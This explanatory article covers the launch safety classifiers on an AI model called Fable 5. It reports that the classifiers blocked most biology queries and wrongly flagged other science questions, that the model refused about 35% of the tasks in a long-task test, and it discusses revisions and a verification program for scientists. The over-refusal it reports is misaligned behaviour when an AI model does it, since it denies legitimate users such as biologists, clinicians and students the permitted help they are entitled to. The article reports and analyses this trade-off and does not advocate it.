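Most of the visible burden of these safeguards fell on people who had no intention of harming anyone. The filter that Anthropic put on Fable 5 at launch blocked almost all biology queries, which affected professional biologists, students, doctors with clinical questions, and people trying to understand a symptom or a laboratory result.

The classifiers also flagged questions from other sciences. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that evaluators gave Fable 5 a test of long tasks called Agents' Last Exam and found that it refused about 35% of them. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private reasoning test because Anthropic's rules on keeping user data would have exposed the questions. Anthropic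 keeps the data partly so that it can look for misuse afterwards.

According to Anthropic, holding the model back until the classifiers were more precise would have delayed it by weeks or months for everyone, including programmers and writers who never ask about biology. The broad filter was clearly better than a delay for those users. Biologists got something closer to no launch at all, though they could still use the Opus models as before.

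For the August revision, Anthropic took advice from outside experts and rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail. The 85% drop in diverted biology requests mostly helped patients, students and clinicians. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

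Some of that restriction would remain even with a very accurate classifier, because the same work can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom that makes a victim's blood pressure collapse. A classifier that reads only the conversation often can't tell which purpose a researcher has, so better training against jailbreaks would not help much, though knowing who the researcher is would help more.

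Anthropic's solution is its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted scientists a more permissive version of its models. When Anthropic released the next versions in September, it judged that they still could not replace the scarce experts who design new weapons, but it kept the same restrictions on advanced biology for everyone outside the programme. Researchers at established institutions can apply and may lose only some time. Scientists who find it harder to prove who they are or what their work is for will lose more. Nobody has published an estimate of how much research the restrictions have delayed.
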